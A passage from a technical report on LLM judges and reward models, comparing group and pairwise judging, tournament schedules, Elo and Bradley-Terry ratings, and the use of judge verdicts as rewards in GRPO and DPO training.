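The same model did less well when it judged whether each solution was correct, one at a time. Selecting solutions by those verdicts gave 69.1%, three points below the comparisons. On these problems, the judge benefited from seeing more than one solution, but seeing two helped as much as seeing 16.

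### Reasoning judges trained on groups

QwQ-32B was trained to solve problems and only prompted to judge. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) trained a reasoning judge directly on groups of solutions. They started from Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model than any version of RRM, and gave it 2 to 16 solutions to each problem, of which at least one and at most half were correct. They trained it with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and rewarded it for choosing a correct solution.

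They discarded prompts longer than 16,000 tokens and let the judge write up to 16,384 tokens. The prompt limit is about four times the one used in RRM's training and the output limit is about twice, which made room for more responses without shortening the output. With 16 solutions, the judge could write 1,024 tokens about each on average, a quarter of what RRM could write about each of two.

The table shows accuracy in percent when the judge chose among eight solutions by Qwen3-1.7B. The first three tests are mathematics competitions and the last is a set of programming problems.

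| Method of selection | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average solution | 45.4 | 37.9 | 25.0 | 33.5 |
| Most common answer | 63.3 | 52.6 | 25.0 | – |
| 1.7B judge, prompted | 48.8 | 38.3 | 26.7 | 34.7 |
| 1.7B judge, trained on mathematics | 65.0 | 54.2 | 36.3 | 36.5 |
| 8B judge, prompted | 65.8 | 55.4 | 38.8 | 41.2 |
| At least one correct solution | 70.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 | 45.6 |

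Before training, the small judge barely beat random choice, but after training it was almost as good at mathematics as a judge nearly five times its size. It also selected well among solutions written by stronger models, although it had trained only on solutions from the smallest model. A small model that fails on a list may therefore lack practice at reading lists, which a developer could easily mistake for a lack of capacity.

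The judge improved much less on programming, even when it trained on programming problems. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that this is because unit tests provide less reliable training labels than checking a mathematical answer, and because comparing programs requires attention to more things, such as efficiency and unusual inputs. Having more to attend to would make larger groups harder to judge, but they did not compare the judge's performance on smaller and larger groups of programs. They also did not train a second judge on pairs, so their results show that group training works, but not how it compares with RRM's method.

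NVIDIA researchers had earlier used groups to create training examples for such judges. In *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025), QwQ-32B made one million selections, each from a group of solutions, and the researchers kept the 565,000 in which it had chosen a correct one. Their trained judge then read subsets of 16 solutions, and they took a vote over eight of its choices. Selection became unstable when they generated more than 32 solutions per problem, which they attribute to being unable to fit all the solutions in one prompt. *GenSelect* works around that limit by using successive rounds.

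### Reasoning first, then a score for each response

*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) describes a design in which one model reads a query with one, two or more responses and writes its reasoning, and a second model uses that reasoning to give each response a numerical score. The number of responses can differ between queries.

Training such a model on a full ranking requires an extension of the Bradley-Terry formula. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices: first the best of all k responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If $s_i$ is the score of the response in place i, the probability of the ranking is

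$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_k) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{k} e^{s_j}}$$

For three responses with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probability that the first ranks highest is 0.665, and the probability that the second then beats the third is 0.731. The probability of the whole ranking is their product, 0.486. With two responses, the formula is the same as Bradley-Terry.

### Reading every response and writing nothing

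Additional responses can't reduce a judge's room for reasoning if the judge writes no text. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes such a judge, built at the University of Washington. It evaluates answers to questions about images and videos, scoring all the answers in one pass.

The input consists of the question, the image or video, and the responses, with a special separator token between one response and the next. The model processes this sequence once. For each response, a small additional network takes the model's internal state at the response's last token and turns it into a score. The training penalty is the cross-entropy

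$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{r_{\text{best}}}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{r_i}}$$

where $r_{\text{best}}$ is the score of the response marked as best. If four responses score 2, 1, 0 and 0 and the first is the best, the formula gives it a probability of 0.61 and the penalty is 0.49. This is the first step of the Plackett-Luce formula. When Yang and colleagues trained on the full ranking instead, average accuracy fell from 64.8% to 63.8%.

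Yang and colleagues describe scoring several responses together as direct comparison, but the model can compare each response only with those before it. It processes text from left to right, so its state at the end of a response depends only on the text up to that point. The first response's score is therefore unaffected by the others, and only the last response's score can draw on all of them. Yang and colleagues shuffled the responses during training to keep the model from favoring particular positions.

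To test the format, they trained single-response versions with the Bradley-Terry penalty. They say the comparison used the same base models and the same 73,000 training examples. The table shows accuracy in percent. In the last two benchmarks, the judge must find the best of four responses, while the others use pairs.

| Benchmark | Molmo2-4B, single → joint | Qwen3-VL-4B, single → joint |
|---|---|---|
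| VL-RewardBench | 57.7 → 62.1 | 67.4 → 63.6 |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 61.9 → 73.8 | 73.5 → 71.2 |
| MM-RLHF RewardBench | 64.7 → 88.8 | 88.8 → 84.7 |
| VideoRewardBench | 60.8 → 64.3 | 58.1 → 64.9 |
| MR²Bench-Image, best of four | 41.2 → 52.5 | 49.6 → 58.8 |
| MR²Bench-Video, best of four | 37.6 → 47.1 | 40.6 → 47.5 |
| Average | 54.0 → 64.8 | 63.0 → 65.1 |

With Molmo2-4B, joint scoring did better on every benchmark, by almost 11 points on average. With Qwen3-VL-4B, it did worse on three of the four benchmarks made of pairs, but better by 9.2 and 6.9 points on those with four responses. The Qwen comparison may be uneven, because the joint scores are almost identical to those the paper gives for its main Qwen model and may therefore come from a model trained on more than the 73,000 examples.

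Joint scoring seems to help most when the judge has to choose among four responses. This could be because the judge sees them together or because its training rewards finding the best of several, but the experiment changed both at once. It measured accuracy with at most four responses, so performance with 16 is untested there.

Joint scoring is much faster than separate scoring when the responses share a long context. On an H100 GPU, it was about 3.9 times as fast for four responses to a video, but only about twice as fast for four responses to an image. Most of the difference comes from processing the shared context once instead of once per response. For N responses of L tokens each and a shared context of q tokens, separate scoring processes N(q + L) tokens and joint scoring processes q + NL. With a 20,000-token video and four 200-token responses, the totals are 80,800 and 20,800, a ratio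 of 3.9. Joint scoring would save far less on long text answers. With the 600-token query and 1,500-token responses from this report's earlier worked example, four responses take 8,400 tokens separately and 6,600 jointly, a ratio of only 1.3.

### Joint scores as rewards

A judge that scores a whole group in one pass can supply rewards for GRPO directly. Yang and colleagues used theirs to train Molmo2-4B on 50,000 open-ended questions, with four responses to each. They also trained Molmo2-4B with the single-response judge and reported the best of several configurations.

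| Benchmark of open-ended answers | Before training | Joint judge | Single-response judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildVision, win rate (%) | 54.6 | 60.2 | 55.8 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 92.4 | 97.0 | 91.6 |
| MMHal | 3.98 | 4.25 | 4.17 |

The reward rose steadily under the joint judge and stayed flat under the single-response judge. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the contrast between responses, which they think makes the training signal more informative. Their explanation fits GRPO, which compares the responses within a group. But their single-response version of Molmo was also much less accurate, and a less accurate judge would give worse rewards in any format.

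### Long lists and ways to shorten them

Search engines have a harder version of the same problem, because they may have to order a hundred documents or more. A reranker is a model that improves the order of a search's first results. According to *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026), developers now train many rerankers with GRPO to reason before they rank. Rank-R1 is rewarded for naming the best document. ERank and GroupRank score each document individually, but their rewards depend on the order of the whole list or group.

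*ReasonRank* (2025) handles long lists with a sliding window, which limits how many passages the reranker reads in one call. With 100 passages, it could order numbers 81 to 100, then 71 to 90, and so on in steps of ten. To reach the top, a relevant passage near the bottom would have to finish in the upper half of several windows in a row. ReasonRank's training therefore rewards more than the order within a single window. Its input, like RRM's, has a fixed maximum size, but one much larger than two.

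In *ECHO*, Wang and Luo (2026) found almost no benefit from a long list. They tried to identify which of several hundred papers an anonymous peer reviewer had written. One program produced a shortlist of 20, and a language model then reordered it. They measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of scores that are 1 when the correct paper is first, 1/2 when it is second, 1/3 when it is third, and so on.

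The first program alone scored 0.364. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked all 20 candidates in one prompt, the score was 0.370. A perfect reranker would have scored at least 0.674, since the correct paper was on the shortlist in 67.4% of cases. GPT-6 Luna, which scored candidates one at a time with a budget of 2,000 reasoning tokens for each, reached 0.445.

The list format may have had little to do with the difference in scores. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also scored 0.364 when it read the candidates separately without reasoning, and the better result came from a different model that reasoned. The list was still demanding. For separate scoring, Wang and Luo allowed up to 1,500 words per candidate, and 20 candidates of that length would take 30,000 words. Recognizing an author's style is also an unusual task for a judge.

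A developer can avoid long lists without going back to pairs. *RankBuffer* (2026) keeps a set of reference responses, ordered from worst to best, and asks the judge to place one new response among them. Suppose there are three references and four new responses. The judge places one new response below all the references, one between the lowest two, and two above all three. Only the last two still need to be ordered, so the judge ranks them in a second call. The judge still reads several responses at once, but in the first step it places only one. It is told to give only the position, with no explanation, so this method doesn't test whether the references would leave too little room for long reasoning.

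A judge can also score three or more responses separately. On RewardBench 2, the four-billion-parameter judge built by Hu and colleagues found the best of four responses 74.6% of the time, and 76.3% when they averaged four scores for each response. The judge applied the same fixed criteria to every response, so it had a common standard without needing all four in one input.

### An experiment that would isolate the two-response limit

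*GenSelect* comes closest to a controlled test, and it found no advantage for pairs. But it tested a judge without special training, only on mathematics and with a large window, and did not record how long the judge reasoned. Training the same model on inputs with different numbers of responses, as suggested earlier, would better test the explanation in *Reward Reasoning Model* if the output budget also varied.

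Researchers could train separate copies of the model on groups of two, four and eight responses from the same collection, using the same amount of training compute for each. Each copy would then choose the best of the same eight responses under output caps of, say, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens per call. The input would have a separate limit so that adding responses didn't reduce the output cap. The researchers would record how much each copy wrote and how often it reached the cap.

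If lists leave the judge too little room to reason, pairs should do clearly better than lists at low token caps, and that advantage should disappear as the cap rises. If the advantage stayed the same at 16,000 tokens, it would need another explanation, such as the additional text distracting the judge. If pairs had no advantage even at 1,000 tokens, limiting the judge to two responses would not be helping it reason.

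The comparison should also account for the number of calls. Finding the best of eight responses by knockout takes seven pairwise calls, so a cap of 16,000 tokens per call would give the pairwise judge a total of up to 112,000 tokens. A second set of runs could cap every judge at 16,000 tokens for the whole task. The pairwise judge would then have about 2,300 tokens per comparison, and the judge that reads all eight responses could use the full 16,000 in one call.

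The researchers should also test mathematics and essays separately. If crowding is a real problem, I expect to find it with essays, where the judge has no solution to reuse. The RMB tests are the closest to that case so far, but DeepSeek-GRM wrote too little there to run out of room.

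## How are two-way verdicts turned into a ranking, and at what cost?

RRM picks the better of two responses, so a developer choosing among eight has to run it several times and combine the verdicts. *Reward Reasoning Model* describes two ways to do this. A knockout tournament finds one winner, while a round robin gives every response a rating.

### The knockout tournament

In RRM's knockout, a program pairs the responses at random and has the judge compare each pair. The losers drop out, and the program repeats this with the winners until one response remains. Eight responses need four matches in the first round, two in the second and one in the third, or seven in total. In general, n responses need n − 1 matches, because each match removes one response until one is left. The number of rounds is log₂ n, rounded up, so 32 responses need five rounds.

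A knockout tournament reveals little about the responses that didn't win. Even with a perfect judge, the loser of the final may not be the second-best response, because the best may have eliminated the second best earlier. With eight responses in a random bracket, the second best reaches the final only if it starts in the opposite half of the bracket from the best, which happens 4/7 of the time (about 57%).

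### The round robin and Elo ratings

In a round robin, the judge compares every response with every other. This takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or 28 for eight responses. The simplest way to rank the responses is to count wins. Guo and colleagues instead use Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo developed for chess.

Every response starts with the same rating. Before a match between A and B, the program computes A's expected score from the two ratings, and after the match it adjusts A's rating by the difference between the result and the expectation:

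$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}, \qquad R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

Here $S_A$ is 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses, and K limits how far one match can move a rating. The choice of starting rating doesn't affect the ranking, and projects use different values. *RoboPhD* (2026), which uses Elo to select among AI agents, sets K to 32. *FaST* (2025), which compares methods of personalizing language models, starts ratings at 1500 and sets K to 16.

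Suppose A has a rating of 1600, B has 1500, and K is 32. A's expected score is 0.64. If A wins, it gains 32 × 0.36 = 11.5 points and B loses the same amount. If B wins, the result is more surprising, so B gains 20.5 points, and the ratings become 1579.5 for A and 1520.5 for B.

Elo's expected score is the Bradley-Terry formula in different units, with a lead of 174 Elo points equal to one point on the Bradley-Terry scale. Elo processes one match at a time, so the same results can produce slightly different ratings depending on their order. *FaST* averages the ratings over 25 random orders to reduce this effect. A developer can also remove it by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all the results at once.

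When every pair of responses has been compared the same number of times, the Bradley-Terry model gives the same ranking as counting wins. It becomes useful when some pairs haven't been compared, because it accounts for how strong each response's opponents were. Xiong and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liusie and colleagues in which the two methods performed almost identically with all comparisons available, and Bradley-Terry did slightly better with only some of them.

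### What eight responses cost

The table uses 848 reasoning tokens per comparison, which is RRM's average on the Reasoning part of RewardBench. The input lengths are those of the earlier worked example, with 600 tokens for the query and instructions and 1,500 for each response.

| Method | Calls | Rounds | Reasoning tokens | Responses read | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 7 | 3 | 5,936 | 14 | 25,200 |
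| Round robin | 28 | 1 | 23,744 | 56 | 100,800 |
| One list of eight | 1 | 1 | Depends on the judge | 8 | 12,600 |

The two-response limit does not save computation, since a knockout takes twice as much input as a single list and a round robin takes eight times as much. The limit spreads the reasoning over more calls, each with its own output budget. Under RRM's cap of 8,192 tokens per call, a knockout of eight responses allows up to 57,344 tokens of output in total.

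Some of the additional reasoning is repeated because the judge starts afresh in every call. With eight responses, a judge that solves a mathematics problem before comparing answers may solve it seven times in a knockout and 28 times in a round robin. *OpenRubrics* (2025) describes a pairwise judge that avoids some of this repetition. One model writes a list of criteria for the query, and another uses the list to reach a short verdict. The developer can store the list and reuse it in every comparison for that query. On 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, this system took 131 seconds without stored criteria, compared with 203 for RRM-7B.

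A knockout can run the matches within a round in parallel, but it must finish each round before starting the next. A round robin can run all 28 matches at once. With enough hardware, it may therefore finish in about a third of the time a knockout takes, even though it does four times the work.

Precautions against position bias require more computation. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) uses knockouts in which five prompted judges vote on each match. Each judge considers a different aspect of the solutions, such as logical soundness, and reads the pair in both orders. A knockout among eight solutions has seven matches, so it takes 7 × 5 × 2 = 70 calls, while having the same five judges assess each solution separately takes 40. With the lengths used in the table, the knockout uses 252,000 input tokens and separate assessment uses 84,000.

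### How errors accumulate

Suppose a judge is right in 90% of matches, its errors are independent, and only one of eight responses is good. That response has to win three matches in a row, which happens with probability 0.9³ = 0.73. With 32 responses it has to win five, and the probability falls to 0.59.

The 90% figure seems reasonable but slightly generous, given Guan and Du's results. When one solution was correct and the other was wrong, the majority of their five judges preferred the correct one in 78.4% to 92.3% of matches, depending on the task and the model that wrote the solutions. At those rates, a single correct solution among eight would survive three rounds 48% to 79% of the time.

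A knockout is much more likely to pick a good response when several are good, because if the judge wrongly eliminates one, another can still win. With the 90% judge and a random bracket, the winner is good 90% of the time if two of the eight responses are good, and 98% of the time if four are.

The order of the matches matters too. A program could keep the current winner and compare it with one new response at a time, which also takes seven comparisons. But the good response would have to win seven in a row if it were in the first comparison, and its overall chance of winning would fall from 0.73 to 0.65. *Random Knockout Tournaments* (2016), a mathematical study, proves for a special case that playing only one match per round is the worst arrangement for the strongest player.

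A round robin tolerates more wrong verdicts, because a response can lose a match and still finish first. If matches between two bad responses are coin tosses and the program breaks ties at random, the single good response finishes first about 86% of the time with the 90% judge.

Voting can do even better than the round robin, with 21 calls instead of 28. With three independent judgments per match, the majority is right 97.2% of the time, so the good response wins all three rounds with probability 0.92.

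However, a judge's votes on the same pair are unlikely to be independent. Suppose the judge is still wrong 10% of the time, but half of those errors come from pairs it gets wrong on every attempt. Three votes then raise the good response's chance of winning to only 0.84.

### Five votes or five aspects

Guan and Du tested how much repeated votes help by replacing their five aspect judges with a single judge that was asked only which solution was better. They compared running it once per match with running it five times. The table shows the percentage of problems for which the selected solution was correct. The problems came from the AIME and HMMT competitions and from HLE, a set of multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of academic knowledge.

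| How one of eight solutions was chosen | GPT-5.2: AIME | HMMT | HLE | Gemini 3.1 Pro: AIME | HMMT | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 66.0 | 26.9 | 12.0 | 96.7 | 50.5 | 48.0 |
| Knockout, one general judgment | 66.7 | 28.0 | 10.3 | 94.7 | 47.3 | 42.7 |
| Knockout, five general judgments | 69.3 | 31.2 | 11.0 | 95.3 | 49.5 | 43.3 |
| Knockout, five aspects | 82.7 | 39.8 | 15.0 | 98.0 | 54.8 | 49.7 |

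Five general judgments were 0.7 to 3.2 points better than one. Five judgments that each looked at a different aspect added a further 2.7 to 13.3 points. Guan and Du attribute this further gain to judges making less correlated errors when they look at different aspects. The aspect instructions may also be better prompts, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

A knockout with a weak judge can do worse than picking the most common answer. This happened on all three tests in the Gemini columns, even with five votes per match. The general judge there was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and older model than the one that wrote the solutions. A knockout ignores how many solutions agree, and this judge wasn't good enough to make up for the lost information.

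A developer could also take votes from several different models, whose errors should be less alike. But the models will differ in reliability, and counting their votes equally has its own risks. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, give each judge k a parameter $\gamma_k$ for how sharply it distinguishes quality:

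$$P(i \succ j \mid \text{judge } k) = \sigma\big(\gamma_k (s_i - s_j)\big)$$

If response i is one point better than j, a judge with γ = 2 prefers i 88% of the time, and one with γ = 0.2 only 55% of the time. The researchers estimate these parameters from the verdicts, without ground-truth labels. In their simulations, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model treats all judges alike, and the uncertainty around its scores shrank as comparisons accumulated, but the error in them did not disappear.

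### RRM's results with eight and 32 responses

To compare the two procedures, Guo and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct write eight solutions to each MATH problem and had RRM choose one. The table shows the percentage of chosen solutions that were correct. The number of calls for Elo is based on the assumption that RRM compares every pair of solutions.

| Method | Calls per problem | RRM-7B | RRM-32B |
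|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout, one judgment per match | 7 | 88.2 | 90.0 |
| Elo, one judgment per match | 28 | 88.5 | 90.3 |
| Knockout, eight votes per match | 56 | 88.7 | 90.4 |
| Elo, eight votes per match | 224 | 88.8 | 90.5 |

Choosing the most common answer gave 86.8%. A perfect selector would have reached only 91.7%, because all eight solutions were wrong for the remaining problems. RRM-32B achieved about 65% of the possible improvement over the most common answer with 7 calls, the fewest of any procedure, and 76% with 224 calls.

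The small gain from a round robin fits the earlier calculation about several good responses. The most common answer was right for 86.8% of problems, so most problems had more than one correct solution, and a knockout could eliminate some of them and still select a correct one. I expect the round robin to have a larger advantage on problems with a single correct solution among eight, but *Reward Reasoning Model* doesn't report those separately.

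The best-of-32 test used PPE's 32 responses to each question. RRM chose one in a knockout tournament, which takes 31 comparisons over five rounds.

| Judge | Overall | GPQA | MATH | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B, five votes per match | 79.7 | 64.3 | 91.8 | 83.0 |
| RRM-32B | 77.4 | 61.1 | 89.8 | 81.3 |
| RRM-7B | 66.8 | 49.2 | 82.0 | 69.1 |
| GPT-4o | 56.0 | 46.3 | 56.9 | 64.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a scalar model | 55.8 | 44.0 | 56.3 | 67.0 |

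RRM-32B beat GPT-4o by 21.4 points overall, but GPT-4o chose from a list instead of comparing pairs, so both the model and the format differ. RRM also had far more room to reason across its 31 calls. The scalar model scored each response separately and did about as well as GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's low score is weak evidence against the list format in particular.

The GPQA results also show that assuming a single good response is pessimistic. RRM-32B judges 67.4% of GPQA pairs correctly, so a lone correct response would win all five rounds only 14% of the time. Yet RRM selected a correct response for 61.1% of the questions, so many of them must have had several correct responses among the 32.

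Neither procedure is always worth the judge calls it requires. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compared a knockout and a full round robin with ProofGrader, a judge that scores each proof once. Both tournaments chose better proofs than random selection did, but ProofGrader chose better proofs than either tournament for every number of proofs tested, and it needed only n calls for n proofs. The paper concludes that a strong scoring method with enough context matters more than repeated comparison.

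Additional matches may also help on some tasks and hurt on others. In *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025), language models graded exam answers and translations in knockout tournaments. The grades agreed more with experts' for exam answers that lasted more rounds, but less for translations that did. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of extra matches, because the responses that last longer are also the better ones, which may be easier or harder to grade.

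### When verdicts form a cycle

A judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, in which case no ranking can agree with all three verdicts. Such a cycle can come from random errors or from the judge favoring different qualities in different comparisons. For example, it might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for detail, and C to A for clarity.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, counted cycles among three models' responses to the same instructions. They used four such sets of models and averaged each verdict over both orders of the responses. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions produced inconsistent preferences, compared with 20.9% to 22.9% with GPT-3.5-Turbo. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts were barely more consistent than chance.

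Both judges are old, but newer ones also produce cycles. Guan and Du's individual judges, which ran on GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave inconsistent preferences in 2% to 11% of triples. A better prompt may not solve the problem. *ELSPR* (2025) cites earlier work that tried six prompt templates and reduced inconsistency only to a limited extent.

GPT-4-Turbo's rate of cycles was highest, at 8.5%, when all three models were about equally good. This limits the harm from cycles, because a mistaken choice between similarly good responses matters little. Position bias explains only some of the cycles. Xu, Ruis and colleagues found no cycles between models when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions, but a developer ranking responses to a single query can't do this.

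The two tournament formats treat a cycle very differently. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D. The winner of a knockout then depends entirely on the draw:

| First round | Final | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A–B and C–D | A–C | C |
| A–C and B–D | B–C | B |
| A–D and B–C | A–B | A |

The developer sees a clear winner in each case and no sign of the cycle, because a knockout never plays all three matches that form it. Mathematical guarantees for knockouts usually assume there are no cycles. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), a survey of methods for learning from comparisons, describes one knockout algorithm whose guarantee requires strong stochastic transitivity: if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C.

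In a round robin, A, B and C each finish with two wins, so the developer can see that the judge hasn't separated them and can have it compare them again. The Bradley-Terry model gives the three equal scores. Elo gives them slightly different scores, which makes the tie harder to see. If all three start at 1500 with a K of 32, and the program processes their matches in the order given, A, B and C finish at 1498.5, 1500.7 and 1500.8, with C ahead only because its win was processed last.

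### Cheaper schedules

Several schedules fall between a knockout and a full round robin. The table shows how many reasoning tokens each uses for eight responses, again assuming 848 tokens per comparison and each pair judged in one order.

| Schedule | Comparisons | Rounds | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 7 | 3 | 5,936 |
| Fixed reference response | 7 | 1 | 5,936 |
| Swiss-style rounds | 12 | 3 | 10,176 |
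| Seeded knockout | 14 | 4 | 11,872 |
| Round robin | 28 | 1 | 23,744 |

With a fixed reference, the judge compares every other response with the same one. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use an "anchor", a response that the model generates by always choosing the most likely next token. Their judge scores both responses in each comparison, so the program can rank the others by how well they did against the anchor. RRM's verdicts would be much less useful here because they give only a winner, so they would only separate responses better than the anchor from those worse. Zhang and colleagues find that even with scores, the method misses small differences between responses it never compares directly.

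When Xu, Ruis and colleagues ranked 20 language models by their win rates against a single baseline model, the order depended on which baseline they used. Comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the results raised the rank correlation with the human votes in Chatbot Arena from 0.950 to 0.964.

A seeded knockout arranges its bracket from a provisional ranking. The program compares seven responses with the anchor, ranks all eight, then pairs the first with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on. This makes strong responses less likely to eliminate each other early. Zhang and colleagues report that this method ranks responses almost as accurately as a round robin, while the results of unseeded knockouts depended heavily on the initial pairings.

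By contrast, Guan and Du tried five random brackets per problem and found that the draw made little difference. The two results are compatible because Guan and Du needed only one correct solution and usually had several to choose from, whereas Zhang and colleagues needed to rank the whole group. When the two best responses meet in an early match, the loser is ranked too low, which harms a full ranking but not the choice of a single correct solution.

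In a Swiss-style tournament, no response is eliminated. Each round pairs responses that have similar records and haven't met yet, so most comparisons are between responses close in quality. Ranking n responses takes about log₂ n rounds, or roughly (n/2) log₂ n comparisons. *DR-Arena* (2026), an automated evaluation of research agents, ranked six agents this way, using four rounds instead of the minimum three to reduce the effect of chance in the early matches. Xu, Ruis and colleagues use a similar method to place a new model on an existing leaderboard. On a leaderboard of 20 models, the new model needs five opponents instead of 19, and they report almost the same rankings as with a full round robin.

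For large collections, developers often judge only a sample of the pairs. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) rates 229 actions with Elo. Comparing every pair once would have taken 26,106 comparisons, but the researchers used 1,717, with each action appearing in about 15. They drew the early pairs at random and chose later ones using the ratings so far. Between 16% and 20% of the comparisons repeated an earlier pair, so a schedule that avoided repeats could have covered more pairs with the same number of comparisons.

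Guo and colleagues also suggest sampling pairs to reduce the computation Elo needs, and RRM's accuracy on MATH rose steadily with the number of comparisons. If the developer needs only the best few responses, the program can concentrate comparisons on those near the cutoff. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* tests a rule that does this by choosing the comparison expected to most reduce uncertainty about which responses belong in the top group. The rule did better than spreading comparisons without regard to the cutoff, but it beat standard adaptive methods only when the judge always gave the same verdict on the same pair, which a reasoning judge that samples its analysis doesn't do.

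When the responses have definite final answers, a program can also skip matches between responses that agree. *Joint Consistency* (2026) describes a knockout that compares only responses with different answers. If eight solutions contain three distinct answers, a developer who treats solutions with the same answer as interchangeable could compare one solution for each answer, which takes two calls instead of seven. However, if the solution chosen for the correct answer has poor working, it could lose to a wrong answer that is better presented.

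Reducing the number of judge calls matters most when the judge runs throughout another model's training. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) made 21 judge calls per query, 25% fewer than the 28 needed to compare every pair. Running time fell by almost as much, from 88.6 hours to 67.8, which suggests that judging took up most of that time.

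## Does a two-response judge work as the reward in training?

GRPO needs a number for every response in a group, but a two-response judge only picks the better response in each pair. The simplest way to get a number from these choices is to have the judge compare every pair and use each response's win rate as its reward.

Win rates show the order of the responses but not how much better one is than another. Suppose a judge ranks eight responses consistently. They win 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 matches, and GRPO turns these totals into values from +1.53 for the best response to −1.53 for the worst. The values are the same whether the best response is far better than the worst or only slightly better.

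A judge that cannot declare a tie has to pick a winner even when two responses are equally good. If all eight solutions to a mathematics problem are correct, a program that checks the answers gives them the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that group. The judge still scores some of them higher than others, perhaps because of style or chance. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which scales these differences up to the usual size.

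### RRM's ratings as rewards

In *Reward Reasoning Model*, Guo and colleagues used Elo ratings instead of plain win rates as rewards. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model, on queries from WebInstruct, a collection of questions from the web. The model wrote eight responses to each query. They matched each response against four random opponents, had RRM-32B judge the resulting 32 matches, and computed the Elo ratings from the results.

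Elo ratings fit easily into GRPO. Each match only moves points from the loser to the winner, so the group's average rating, which GRPO subtracts, stays at the starting value.

The random draw saved no judge calls at this group size. Eight responses form only 28 different pairs, so a full round robin would have judged every pair once in 28 matches instead of 32. If each response's four opponents are all different, the draw covers about 23 of the 28 pairs on average, and about nine matches are repeats that give a second vote on the same pair. Sampling does save calls in larger groups. With 16 responses and four opponents each, it takes 64 matches instead of 120.

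Judging one query would have taken about 27,000 tokens at the 848 tokens per match assumed earlier. The judge was also more than four times the size of the model being trained.

Accuracy on GPQA and MMLU-Pro rose steadily during training, although Guo and colleagues show the results only in a plot. The training used no reference answers, which makes the method attractive for questions that a program can't check. But some of RRM-32B's own training pairs came from a part of WebInstruct with verified answers, so those answers may have influenced the rewards indirectly. The test limited each response to about 8,000 tokens, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning to finish within the limit.

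### Using verdicts to label pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no number for each response. It trains a model on pairs in which someone has marked the better response, $y_w$, and the worse one, $y_l$. For each pair, the penalty is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model now gives a response, $\pi_0$ is the probability it gave before training, and β sets how strongly changes in these probabilities count. The formula is the Bradley-Terry penalty with the change in log-probability in place of a score. A two-response judge supplies exactly the label that DPO needs, with one call per pair and no tournament.

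Guo and colleagues had three judges label the same 80,000 queries and their responses from Tülu 3, then trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on each set of labels. They tested the trained models on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests where a language model compares the answers.

| Source of the labels | Arena-Hard score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 18.3 | 16.7–20.0 |
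| GPT-4o | 51.9 | 48.9–54.8 |
| RRM-7B | 53.8 | 52.1–55.7 |
| RRM-32B | 55.4 | 52.8–58.1 |

The model trained on RRM-32B's labels scored highest, but its interval overlaps with those of the other two trained models. Training on GPT-4o's labels raised the score by 33.6 points, compared with 37.1 for RRM-32B's labels, so most of the improvement did not depend on using RRM. RRM-7B's result is still useful to developers because RRM-7B is a small judge that anyone can run, and it did about as well as GPT-4o or better here.

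### Training directly on the verdicts

Hong and colleagues designed a version of GRPO that takes pairwise verdicts without first converting them into ratings. They start from the fact that a response's reward minus the group average equals the average of its differences from every response in the group:

$$r_i - \bar r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} (r_i - r_j)$$

GRPO's standard deviation can also be written in terms of these differences. The program therefore never needs the rewards themselves, and Hong and colleagues replace each difference with a number $d_{ij}$ taken from the judge's verdict on responses i and j. It is positive if i won and negative if j won. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the value that GRPO uses to update the model becomes

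$$\hat A_i = \frac{\sum_{j} d_{ij}}{\sqrt{\frac{G}{2(G-1)} \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}^2}}$$

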